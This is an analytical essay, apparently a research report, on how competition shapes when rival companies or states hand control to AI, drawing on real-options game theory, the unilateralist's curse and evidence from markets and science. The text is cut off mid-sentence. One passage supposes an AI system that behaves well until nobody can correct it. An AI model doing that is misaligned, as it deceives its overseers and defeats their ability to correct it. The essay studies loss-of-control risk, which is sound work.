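Suppose that two companies each earn 10 a year. If one hands control to AI, it earns 16 and its rival drops to 7. Once both have done so, each earns 12. All these profits rise and fall with demand, and each company that makes the move takes a one-off loss, which is the human control it gives up. Until its rival follows, the leader earns an extra 16 − 12 = 4, while the rival loses 10 − 7 = 3. Since 4 is less than twice 3, the two can hold back together. They will wait until demand is three times as high as a company certain of going first would need. If the leader could earn 19 instead of 16, its extra profit would be 7, which is more than twice 3, and they would race.

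The arrangement is safer when falling behind causes larger losses, because a company that is losing a lot will follow quickly, so its rival can expect only a short lead. This fails if the losses would bankrupt the company before it could follow, because the leader could then expect to keep its lead permanently.

Pawlina and Kort point out that this kind of joint waiting requires existing profits, which the actors in the previous section's game did not have. (Weeds's firms have no profits to protect either, but each has an option that the other's project endangers.) In AI, the most plausible candidates for joint waiting are established companies in a market where most of the savings from handing control to AI would soon go to customers through lower prices. These companies would gain little if they all handed over control, and might put it off for a long time. A start-up with no profits to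 lose has no such reason to wait, so a single serious entrant could end the joint waiting.

### When second place is better

A firm may also want its rival to move first, because the second mover can learn from the first one's mistakes, copy what worked and pay less. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models a market that two firms can enter and assumes that the follower's entry cost is at most half the leader's. After the second entry, the two share the market's profit equally. Both firms would then rather be second, so instead of racing, each waits for the other to enter, which economists call a war of attrition.

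In their numerical example, the leader pays 1 to enter and the follower pays 0.5. A lone firm would enter when the market's yearly profit reached 0.0485, but with two firms, neither considers entering until profit reaches 0.097, twice as much. Because the follower's cost is lower, it will enter immediately after the leader, so the leader can count on only half the market.

Above 0.097, each firm would gain by entering but would gain more if the other went first. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each enters at random, at a yearly rate of

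(half the market's profit − interest on the leader's cost) / (leader's cost − follower's cost).

Each firm's yearly rate of entry is what it gives up by waiting another year, divided by what it saves if its rival enters first. At a profit of 0.10 and an interest rate of 4%, that rate is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.5, or 2%. The chance that either firm has entered within four years is only 15.4%. Even when profit is ten times as high, there is a 16% chance that neither firm enters within a year.

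This waiting lowers the firms' combined value, which is 38.5% less than it would be under a planner who maximised their total profit. The loss would still be 27.7% if both firms knew in advance which of them had to lead, so uncertainty about who will lead explains only part of it. The planner would also never let the second firm enter, because in this model a second entrant adds costs without adding any profit. Still, Dai and colleagues show that competition can reduce an option's value by delaying its use as well as by hastening it. If handing control to AI would be safe and beneficial, companies that each waited for another to prove it could delay the benefits for years.

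The follower in this model is certain to pay less, but it learns nothing about whether the market is worth entering. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models that include this kind of learning. In one of Hoppe's own models, a new technology either raises profits or does nothing, and both firms learn which when the first one adopts it. The firms race to adopt if success is likely enough, but otherwise each prefers to let the other find out. A small fall in the probability of success can therefore make both firms better off, because they gain more from ending the race than they lose from the lower chance of success.

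The worked example of the previous sections shows the same reversal. Let p be the probability that the AI system is trustworthy, so that going first is worth 200p − 100. Suppose that a follower keeps a share s of the prize, sees how the leader's system turns out before it must choose, and suffers nothing if that system fails. Following is then worth 100ps, which is better than going first as long as

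p < 1/(2 − s).

If the follower can still get half the prize, leading is better than following only when p is above two thirds. At the original p of 0.6, each actor would prefer the other to go first. At 0.9, leading is worth 80 and following is worth 45. Growing confidence in AI could therefore make rivals rush when they would otherwise have waited, even if nothing else about their competition had changed.

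The result depends heavily on whether the follower is safe from the leader's failure. If that failure would also impose a loss of 100 on the follower, going first is better at every value of p, again assuming that going first keeps the rival out. Moving second is therefore an advantage only if the follower can survive the leader's failure. If a logistics company let AI run its warehouses and lost its customers as a result, its competitors could learn from the failure. They would be much less able to use the lesson if the failure spread across the country's power grid.

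The failure must also be visible in time. Hoppe's model assumes that a single adoption reveals whether the technology is worth adopting, but an AI system that behaved well until nobody could correct it would at first look like a success, and followers might copy it. Hoppe also describes a model by Kapur in which each adoption gives only a partial signal, so the remaining firms go through a series of waiting contests. That seems closer to AI. Waiting also saves a follower little if the main loss in a handover is the organisation's own skilled staff, because the follower would still lose its staff when it copied the leader.

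### When rivals cannot read each other

As the previous section explained, some of the value of waiting survives in a winner-takes-all market if neither rival knows the other's costs. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's numerical results, how much survives depends strongly on the spread of costs a firm considers possible. The first column below gives the cost that one rival in ten exceeds, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

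| Spread of possible costs | Trigger, as a multiple of the break-even level | Share of a lone firm's value that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1.30 | 41% |
| 2.2 | 1.21 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 15% |
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 4% |

A lone firm in this example would wait until 1.56. A firm that is very unsure of its rival keeps a little more than half of its margin above break-even, because the rival may well wait much longer. Haste causes only part of the lost value, since one of the two firms must end up with nothing however patient they are. Hoppe reports a similar finding by Hendricks, who changed Fudenberg and Tirole's game so that firms are unsure of their rival's ability to innovate. The first adoption then comes later, and competition no longer removes the whole advantage of adopting first.

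When a company or state is considering handing control to an AI system, the main things its rivals can't see are how much it values human control and how reliable it thinks the system is. Outsiders can hardly measure either, so considerable uncertainty between rivals seems realistic, though it won't restrain an actor that overestimates its rival's eagerness to hand over control. Disclosing that two equally matched rivals were both close to a handover could make matters worse by removing the doubt that had kept them waiting.

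### A large lead

Openness about costs can help when the rivals are clearly unequal. In the same winner-takes-all market, a firm that knows it has the lower cost can wait until just before its rival would break even. Lambrecht and Perraudin find that when one firm has a moderate cost advantage, the two firms are worth more in total if they know each other's costs. With β at 2, the leader can wait as long as a lone owner would only if its rival's cost is at least double its own. If the rival's cost is 20% higher, the leader must invest when the benefits reach 1.2 times its own cost.

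A smaller lead is enough if the follower keeps part of the market, because the rival then has less reason to try to move first. In Pawlina and Kort's model, the leader moves at its own preferred time or when the rival would first want to preempt it, whichever comes earlier. The results below apply this rule to the previous section's game, where two actors eventually share the profit equally and a lone owner moves at a profit of 0.08.

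| Rival's extra cost | Profit at which the leader moves | Leader's share of a lone owner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.053 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.061 | 45% |
| 20% | 0.069 | 56% |
| 31% | 0.080 | 62% |

With a lead of about 31%, the leader can wait exactly as long as a lone owner. It still earns less, because the rival will eventually take half the profit. If the rival's cost is more than 50% higher, the rival never wants to go first.

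A lead doesn't always prolong the waiting, though. The two companies that earned 10 each and held back together would still hold back if their costs of moving differed by up to 25%. Beyond that, the leader expects such a slow response that going first becomes attractive, the rival anticipates this, and they race. The first handover of control then comes at less than a quarter of the demand they would otherwise have waited for. The leader can choose its time freely only when the difference exceeds 40%, and even then it moves at a third of that demand. Weakening one of two evenly matched companies, for example by regulating only that one, could therefore start the race it was meant to prevent.

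Pawlina and Kort find that when two firms are racing to invest first, the weaker one can gain from a rise in its own investment cost. The higher cost makes it less of a threat, so the leader delays investing and the weaker firm keeps its old profits for longer. A company that credibly constrained itself might benefit in the same way, but only if the leading rival responded by waiting.

These models assume that the cost difference between firms never changes. In AI, a laggard can catch up by copying methods, hiring staff and buying computing power, so a six-month lead protects roughly six months of waiting, and only if the leader knows it is ahead. The models also give the lead to the firm with the lower cost. If that cost represents the human control an actor gives up, the actor best placed to wait may be the one that values human control least. By contrast, a developer that leads because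 its systems are more reliable has time to wait and may also care about what it would learn.

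## When competition ends the waiting early, who loses?

So far, the value of waiting has meant what an actor gains by holding back. Society as a whole also has an option, because it can still decide whether and how to hand over control. Competition can destroy every company's private option without society losing anything, and a single impatient company can end society's option while giving up little of its own.

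### When only the companies lose

Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, studied an industry that any number of small firms can join. Each pays a fixed cost to enter, and each new entrant lowers the price. Leahy showed that firms can do no better than to enter at the same price as a firm that expected no competitors, even though competition leaves them no profit beyond their costs.

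With the numbers used earlier for two rivals, including an entry cost of 1, a lone firm enters when the price reaches 0.08 a year. With free entry the price can never rise above 0.08, because new firms arrive whenever it gets there. A formula in Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, then gives the worth of having entered at a price of p as

25p − (p/0.08)².

| Price at entry | Worth of entering if nobody can follow | Worth of entering with free entry |
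|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.08 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A firm that enters at 0.08 just recovers its cost, so its option is worth nothing. But a firm that entered at 0.04, under the usual rule of entering once benefits cover costs, would lose a quarter of what it paid. Competition limits the gain from waiting, because the price never rises above 0.08, but it also removes the high later prices that would have rewarded an early entrant. These two effects cancel, so competition doesn't change the price that triggers entry.

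Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010), in *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, find the same for firms that each make one large investment and don't react to one another. Later entrants cost such a firm the same amount whenever it enters, so it can ignore them when choosing its entry date.

Leahy also compared the firms' timing with a social planner's, and the two coincide, according to the survey by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues. Firms still wait, and waiting still does some good, but customers get the benefit through lower prices. If thousands of small retailers were deciding whether to let AI run their stockrooms, and a failure would hurt only the retailer concerned, competition could eliminate every retailer's option value without creating a problem to correct.

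Unlike in the races described earlier, a small entrant here never has the market to itself, so there is no temporary monopoly to fight over. *Market-Entry Sequencing* finds that when two large firms watch each other, the first to enter does so too early and runs a higher risk of bankruptcy. Knowing more about one's rivals can therefore cause a social loss, although the paper leaves open whether its benchmark covers customers or only the firms.

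### From one firm to many

Most industries lie between a lone owner and Leahy's crowd. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, models any number of equal firms that can each expand little by little, and concludes that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait. In his example with constant price sensitivity, which Steg also uses, a 1% higher price reduces demand by γ%. With n firms, the premium, meaning the amount by which a new unit's worth exceeds its cost when firms expand, works out at

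1/(nγ − 1).

With γ at 1.5 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| Number of firms | Price at which they expand | Premium over cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 200% |
| 2 | 0.120 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.092 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.086 | 7% |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0% |

Ten competitors still wait before expanding. The price at which they expand never falls below 0.08, which is twice the level under the usual rule. Competition removes the extra delay of a firm that holds back output to keep its price up. According to Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, Novy-Marx made much the same point, that the option values in Grenadier's model are really the profits of firms with few competitors.

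A different objection is that Grenadier's firms respond to demand but not to each other, as if each had fixed its expansion plan in advance. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, point out that a firm able to react would expand slightly ahead of plan and take the growth its rivals were waiting for. Once firms can react, there is an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing. Steg proves that this can happen with only two firms and calls it a "preemption trap".

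Steg also finds a way out of the trap. Suppose the price at which both firms expand falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that expands early then brings forward its rival's future expansion as well as its own, which makes expanding early unprofitable. With γ at 1.5, two firms can start out waiting for a price as high as 0.12, as in Grenadier's model, but that price falls towards 0.08 as they grow. If companies hand over control to AI in small steps that their rivals can see, they might restrain each other in a similar way. This restraint would be fragile because it depends on each company expecting the other to speed up in response and on neither hiding its steps.

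### When better information makes competition worse

In all these models, the firms watch demand and have nothing to learn about whether the investment is a mistake. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) adds this kind of learning. In its model, a project is either good or bad, and two firms occasionally receive signals that are right more often than not. The first firm to invest gets the larger share of a good market. Its investment also reveals whether the project is good, so the other firm never pays for a bad one.

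In one of the paper's examples, investing costs 5, and a good project is worth 11.25 to a leader, about 5.6 to a follower, and 10 to each firm if both invest at once. The firms start out 40% confident that the project is good. The paper's formulas imply that they begin to race when their confidence reaches 47%. Leading is still worth 0.29 at that point, so preemption reduces the option value without quite eliminating it. At 53% or higher, neither firm would rather follow, and both invest without waiting to see what happens to the other.

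If the signals improve so that they are right 60% of the time, one good signal raises the firms' confidence that the project is good to 50%, and the chance that both invest at once is a third. If they are right 64% of the time, the same signal raises confidence to 54%, and both firms are certain to invest at once. If the project is bad, society then pays for two failed investments. Thijssen and colleagues find that welfare, which here includes both customers' gains and profits, falls as accuracy rises from about 57% to 63%. It recovers after that, but stays below what a monopoly would achieve.

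They also simulated 1,000 markets with poor information and 1,000 with good information. In the markets with good information, signals were right 80–90% of the time instead of 60–70% and arrived more than three times as often. On average, two competing firms produced more welfare than a monopoly when information was poor, and less when it was good. Waiting is nearly worthless when information is poor, so competition affects welfare mainly by lowering prices. Good information makes waiting valuable, but competing firms act too early to get the full value, while a monopolist does get it.

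The simulations cover only markets in which firms race and a bad project harms only its investors. Still, they give some reason to doubt that better safety tests alone would protect the option value of human control. Better tests would make waiting more valuable, but a race could waste much of that added value, and an encouraging early result might set off several handovers of control at once.

### Harm to outsiders

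Leahy's result depends on prices making a firm's gains and losses roughly match society's. The firm's revenue reflects what its output is worth to customers, and its costs reflect what society gives up. They no longer match if handing control to AI can harm people who are neither the firm's owners nor its customers.

In the worked example, handing over now was worth 20 to the actor and waiting was worth 54. Suppose handing over to an untrustworthy system, which the actor has with probability 0.4, would also harm outsiders by 200. For society as a whole, handing over now is then worth 20 − 0.4 × 200 = −60, while waiting is still worth 54. The actor bears only 34 of the 114 that society loses from an early handover.

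If a rival is 70% likely to move during the wait and would take the whole prize, waiting is worth only 0.3 × 54 = 16.2 to the actor. The actor gains 3.8 by handing over control at once, so it does. For society, waiting would have been better, because there was a 30% chance that the rival would hold back and the actor would learn the truth. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 54 − 0.7 × 60 = −25.8 to society, and the actor's move lowers this to −60, a loss of 34.2.

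Ending the waiting early also deprives others of information they would have used. When a shop lets AI run its stockroom too early, other shops can go on learning, but a handover that ends everyone's choice makes any later evidence useless to all of them. If another year of supervised use is worth 34 to each of five countries, a country that cuts it short loses 34 itself and makes the other four lose 136 in total, which doesn't appear in its own accounts.

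### The least patient actor

If one handover is enough to end society's option, the option lasts only until the first actor moves. The average actor's patience hardly matters. Let each of five actors have a 5% chance of moving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them moves is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23,

and society's option is more likely than not to be gone after 2.7 years.

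| Number of actors | Chance that one moves within a year | Half-life of society's option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.5 years |
| 2 | 10% | 6.8 years |
| 5 | 23% | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 40% | 1.4 years |

With five actors, a safety question that takes ten years to answer has an 8% chance of being settled before the waiting ends. Each actor could truthfully call itself cautious, since it would probably wait more than a decade on its own.

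The danger is the same 23% if four actors each have a 1% yearly chance of moving and the fifth has a 20% chance. Persuading the four never to move would lower it only to 20%, while halving the fifth actor's chance would lower it to about 14%. Promises of restraint from actors that were already patient therefore do little to reduce the danger if nobody can influence the impatient one.

Independence is a strong assumption. Actors that all respond to the same news will tend to move in the same years, which leaves more years in which nobody moves. In the extreme case where all five would move on the same news, the danger is only 5% a year. Fear of rivals raises the danger. Four rivals with a 5% chance each amount to a yearly loss rate of about 20%. At that rate, in the earlier model of a rival as a random event, an owner commits when the value reaches 1.33 times the cost instead of twice the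 cost. An actor that starts with a 5% chance of moving may therefore become more likely to move once it has counted its rivals.

### The unilateralist's curse

Removing the rivalry would not fully solve this problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actors who care only about the common good. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing dangerous research, and each estimates the step's value with a random error. The actor with the highest estimate decides for all of them, and that estimate is usually too high.

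Let the step's true value be −1 and the typical error also be 1. A single actor wrongly judges the step worthwhile 16% of the time. With N actors, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50% for four actors and 58% for five. None of them is selfish, and none is biased towards acting. Irreversibility makes the problem sharper, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

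One of the paper's historical cases combines the curse with a race. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

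*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of acting alone, and the model supports it to some extent. If a step is truly worth +1, a single decision maker would wrongly reject it 16% of the time, but five independent actors would almost never all do so. For ordinary inventions, this is a strong argument against letting one body decide. It is weaker for handing over control, because people who wrongly refuse a handover this year lose time but can accept it next year, whereas they can't take back one that they wrongly accepted.

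Actors who understand the curse can correct for it by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In an example where true values and errors are equally spread out, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only at 1 or more. Their working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes a cruder remedy that works nearly as well, which is to let one member of the group decide, even if that member is chosen only for being the tallest. In the example above, that would cut the chance of a mistake among five actors from 58% to 16%.

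Both remedies require an actor to defer to others who share its aims. Companies and states have much less reason to defer when they expect to lose a market or a war by doing so. Requiring every actor's consent has the opposite defect, because the most pessimistic member can block a step that would benefit everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

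The model also assumes that actors err independently. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. This makes it less likely that one of them misjudges a system while the others are right, but more likely that all of them misjudge it together.

### When no single move is decisive

Control could also pass to AI in many small handovers, none of which ends society's option by itself. Suppose people can reverse course until three of the five actors have handed over control. With the same 5% yearly chance for each actor, the half-life of society's option rises from 2.7 years to 13.5. The curse also weakens, because when the true value is −1, the chance that at least three of the five misjudge it is about 3%, compared with 58% for at least one. A single impatient or overconfident actor no longer decides for everybody, and the others may learn from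 its experience while they can still use what they learn.

These figures assume that the first handover does not hasten the next. If it gives the first actor a cost advantage, its competitors will become more likely to hand over control each year, and the 13.5 years could shrink quickly. No actor faces a moment when its own choice clearly matters, either. If one of a thousand companies removes a thousandth of people's ability to reverse course, it bears perhaps a thousandth of the harm it adds. Leahy's reassuring result would apply only if the company had to pay for the rest.

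## What do experiments and markets show about competition and waiting?

Theoretical models give conflicting answers about how long rivals wait. Small firms in Leahy's model wait as long as a lone owner would, and firms in Weeds's model may wait even longer, but evenly matched firms in a preemption race wait much less. Researchers have tested parts of this theory in a laboratory game, a property market, a branch of biology and the stock market.

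### When rivals stop responding to uncertainty

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) had students act as investors. According to their 2008 working paper, each of the 72 students drew a private cost between 50 and 80 in every round and watched the value of a project, which started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% five times a second. A student could invest and earn the value minus the cost, but the project could vanish at any moment. The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 in random groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything, and then ten more alone.

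A student playing alone faces McDonald and Siegel's problem and should wait for a value well above the cost. A student in a group is in much the same position as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction, who must trade a larger profit against a greater chance of losing. If there were no danger of the project vanishing, a student with cost C should invest at a value of

(2C + 80)/3.

This is what the lower of the two rivals' costs would be on average if both were higher than the student's. The risk that the project will vanish lowers the level a little. The formula doesn't depend on how the project's value moves, so competitors should hardly respond to conditions that would make a lone investor wait longer.

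To test this, Anderson and colleagues gave half of the students projects that lasted 29 seconds on average. The other half had projects that grew more slowly but lasted 67 seconds, which makes waiting more valuable. Volatility was nearly the same in both groups.

| Value at which a student invests | Short-lived projects | Long-lived projects |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, alone, at the average cost of 65 | 98 | 117 |
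| Theory, in a group of three, at the same cost | at most 70 | at most 70 |
| Observed median, alone | about 80 | about 87 |
| Observed median, in a group of three | 66–67 | 66–67 |

Competition lowered the median by about a sixth for short-lived projects and by almost a quarter for long-lived ones, leaving no significant difference between the two medians. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the rounds, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5%.

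The students also invested much too early when they were alone, so rivals aren't the only reason people fail to wait. Practice made competitors hastier. They began by investing at 7 or 8 points above cost, but by the last of the 25 rounds the fitted trend had fallen to about 4 points for short-lived projects and 3 for long-lived ones. The best fixed margin against the rivals they faced was 7.5 points. Losing a round to a faster rival may make a stronger impression than winning one for a small profit. Still, the students' average earnings stayed close to what the theory predicted.

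The stakes were low, since each student took home about $20. The software blocked any investment at a loss, so investing too early could only reduce a student's profit. Students couldn't see whether a rival had moved until the round was over, so the experiment can't show whether rivals who watch each other would hold back together, as they sometimes do in Weeds's model.

Property developers have far more at stake. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects (buildings of individually owned flats) built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how local prices and the volatility of those prices affected the likelihood that a site would be developed in a given month. A typical rise in volatility (one standard deviation) lowered that likelihood by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices would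 have.

Dislike of risk would also make developers build less in volatile times, even if waiting had no option value, but it wouldn't make them wait less when others might build nearby. Bulan and colleagues therefore counted the rival projects within a kilometre of each site over the next four years. With the average number of rivals, 23, the typical rise in volatility reduced building by 13%. With 50% more rivals, it reduced building by only 9%. For the 5% of projects with the most rivals, volatility made practically no difference.

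The number of rivals had no detectable effect of its own on when developers built, but competition made them respond less to uncertainty. The laboratory competitors likewise stopped responding to conditions that should have made them patient. If AI developers behave the same way, discovering that the technology is less predictable than they thought might not slow them down, even though each would have slowed down without rivals.

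The Vancouver result is stronger than some theory suggests. In Leahy's and Grenadier's models, even when there are many competitors, they wait for a higher price when prices are more volatile. Bulan and colleagues call their support for models in which competition erodes the option "unambiguous", but this seems too strong. The estimate behind the drop from 13% to 9% is significant only at the 10% level, though some other ways of counting rivals give firmer results. They also counted only projects that were eventually built, and developers could not have known at the time which projects those would be.

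Bulan and colleagues also found that, at a given price level, developers built faster both when they expected prices to rise and when they expected them to fall. They connect the second result to a model by Grenadier in which two owners "panic" and each rushes to build before the other while the market is still worth entering. This suggests that bad news can start a race as well as good news. A company that thought its chance to profit from AI was slipping away might hurry for the same reason.

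It is unclear how much these developers lost by waiting less. Bulan and colleagues cite an estimate from Seattle that the option to wait made up only about 6% of the value of undeveloped industrial land. If the option is worth that little, competition can't destroy much value by removing it.

### When haste lowers quality

Students and property developers wait for a better price, while scientists who wait can improve their work, which is closer to testing an AI system for longer before relying on it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines 20,434 protein structures, each the first for its protein in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The laboratory that publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, so laboratories often race. The archive records when each laboratory collected its data and submitted its structure, along with objective measures of the structure's quality,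 such as image resolution.

Hill and Stein used features known in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite each protein structure. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Laboratories also finished these promising structures two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Careless scientists choosing promising proteins can't fully explain the lower quality, because the difference also appears among projects run by the same laboratory head.

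Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia care less about being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. The consortia spent more time on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less. The quality of the structures fell as importance rose in both groups, but more steeply in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate shortened work on promising structures by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that importance and difficulty are related in the same way in both groups, and the consortia worked on simpler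 proteins on average.

Evidence from actual races supports the conclusion less well. Laboratories in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. A human protein was 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, and they estimate that the added competition shortened the work by two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. If actual races accounted for this whole effect, each race would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either fear of rivals is far more common than actual races, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

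The most direct evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would need to finish an imagined project. The average answer was 17 months among those told that a rival was very unlikely and 11 among those told that one was very likely. Hill and Stein randomly assigned these versions, so differences between projects can't explain the gap. Scientists in every other field surveyed also said they would finish sooner when a rival was more likely. However, the answers are hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the biologists contacted responded in full.

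The biologists who expected a rival planned to spend about a third less time, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Some of the time saved may therefore come from working harder or putting other projects aside, rather than from carelessness. The difference would matter a great deal for AI, because a company that tested its systems just as thoroughly in less time would lose little by hurrying, unless some faults took time to appear.

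The race for priority is also less severe than a winner-takes-all contest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. The theory predicts that rivals will race much less when the runner-up still gets most of the prize. Yet the biologists would give up a third of their time when they expected a rival. Perhaps the lost attention matters more to them than the lost publication, or they fear defeat more than its consequences justify. If they do fear it too much, leaving a larger share for the runner-up might slow an AI race less than the models predict, because companies and states would also have to believe they would receive it.

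The lower quality mattered because about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of the resolution that scientists consider necessary for designing drugs. But later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually required a new experiment, typically costing $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The race in structural biology thus wasted a lot of money but did little permanent damage, whereas nobody could repair a handover of control in this way.

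### A race too fast for people

The race for speed in stock trading has already removed people from individual decisions. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers on another may briefly be out of date, and whoever accepts them first makes a profit. High-frequency trading firms leave this to computers, which they place next to the exchange's own to save time, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research in *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

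Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, each had about one race a minute, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. A race most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is too short for a person to approve a trade.

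Aquilina and colleagues report that six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses in stock-trading races. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but the total at stake in the world's stock markets was around $5 billion a year. A handful of rivals can evidently keep up an expensive race over tiny prizes, so having only a few leading AI developers does not guarantee restraint.

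Each of these firms can switch off its programs, so none has handed over control in the sense used here. But a firm that put a person back in charge of every trade would lose every race, so it could reverse its decision only by giving up this part of its business. If all the firms slowed down together, they could do so at little cost to anyone else. Competitors can therefore lose the ability to take back control individually while still having it as a group.

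Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on market design. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so even the smallest lead decides who gets the trade. The paper proposes batch auctions instead, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A trader 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. If news arrived earlier, several traders would get their orders in and would have to compete on price.

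Faster computers did not end the race. According to slides on the proposal, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, profit opportunities stayed roughly constant no matter how much speed increased. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade promptly, by 17%. They calculated this from the existing market, without observing a change of rules.

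Batch auctions don't require firms to trust that their rivals will slow down, because being slightly faster no longer earns a firm anything. But an exchange can impose such a rule only because every order passes through its computers, and decisions to hand control to AI don't all pass through one place. Computers would also keep making the trading decisions after the race for speed had ended, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to judge a trade. A remedy for racing over AI could likewise fail to restore human control if it came after the handover.

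The trading studies don't show whether firms automated earlier than they would have without rivals, because they measure a race among firms that had already automated. None of the evidence concerns an irreversible loss that falls on everyone. Hasty students earned a few cents less, developers risked mainly their own money and their lenders', and biologists could replace a poor structure with a better one. Slow traders lost money to fast ones, but the market kept operating. If one actor's haste could permanently harm all the others, the winner would suffer too and might be more careful.

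## Does a catastrophe that would hit everyone restrain a race?

Tan argues that a shared danger would not stop a race, however large the danger. Tan's model first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*, and in the May 2026 revision the size of the catastrophe still has no effect on when rivals move. The algebra is simple and mostly correct, but it assumes that the rival will move whatever the actor does.

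### Why the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither can undo a deployment that goes wrong, so deploying comes close to handing over control. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The two positions are worth

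leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that asks whether leading is better than following subtracts one line from the other, and the loss drops out. Leading is better once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

which does not contain D. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI is safe with probability 0.6, each state loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets no share of the prize.

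| Value of the prize | Worth of leading | Worth of following | Both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −4.4 | −4 | −8.4 |
| 1.67 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| 5.00 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 8.33 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 15.00 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Leading becomes better than following at 1.67, the preemption threshold. The leader breaks even only at

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π] = 8.33.

A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and hold out for

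[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π = 15.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range between 1.67 and 8.33, where each state expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more if the other deploys first. Between 8.33 and 15, the leader gains, but the two states together still lose. Even the planner's threshold of 15 isn't especially cautious, because the planner considers only the two racers. If a catastrophe would also cause a loss of 20 to the rest of the world, a planner who included everyone would wait for 28.3.

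Doubling the loss from the catastrophe to 20 leaves the preemption threshold at 1.67 but raises the break-even level to 15, so the suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's formal statement of this subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) When the follower gets nothing, any catastrophe, however small, creates a suicide region. If the follower kept a quarter of the prize, the loss would have to exceed 1.25 to create one.

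### When each rival thinks it is the safer one

The catastrophe stops cancelling when a state thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Letting the rival lead then seems more dangerous, which adds

D × (π of its own AGI − π of the rival's)

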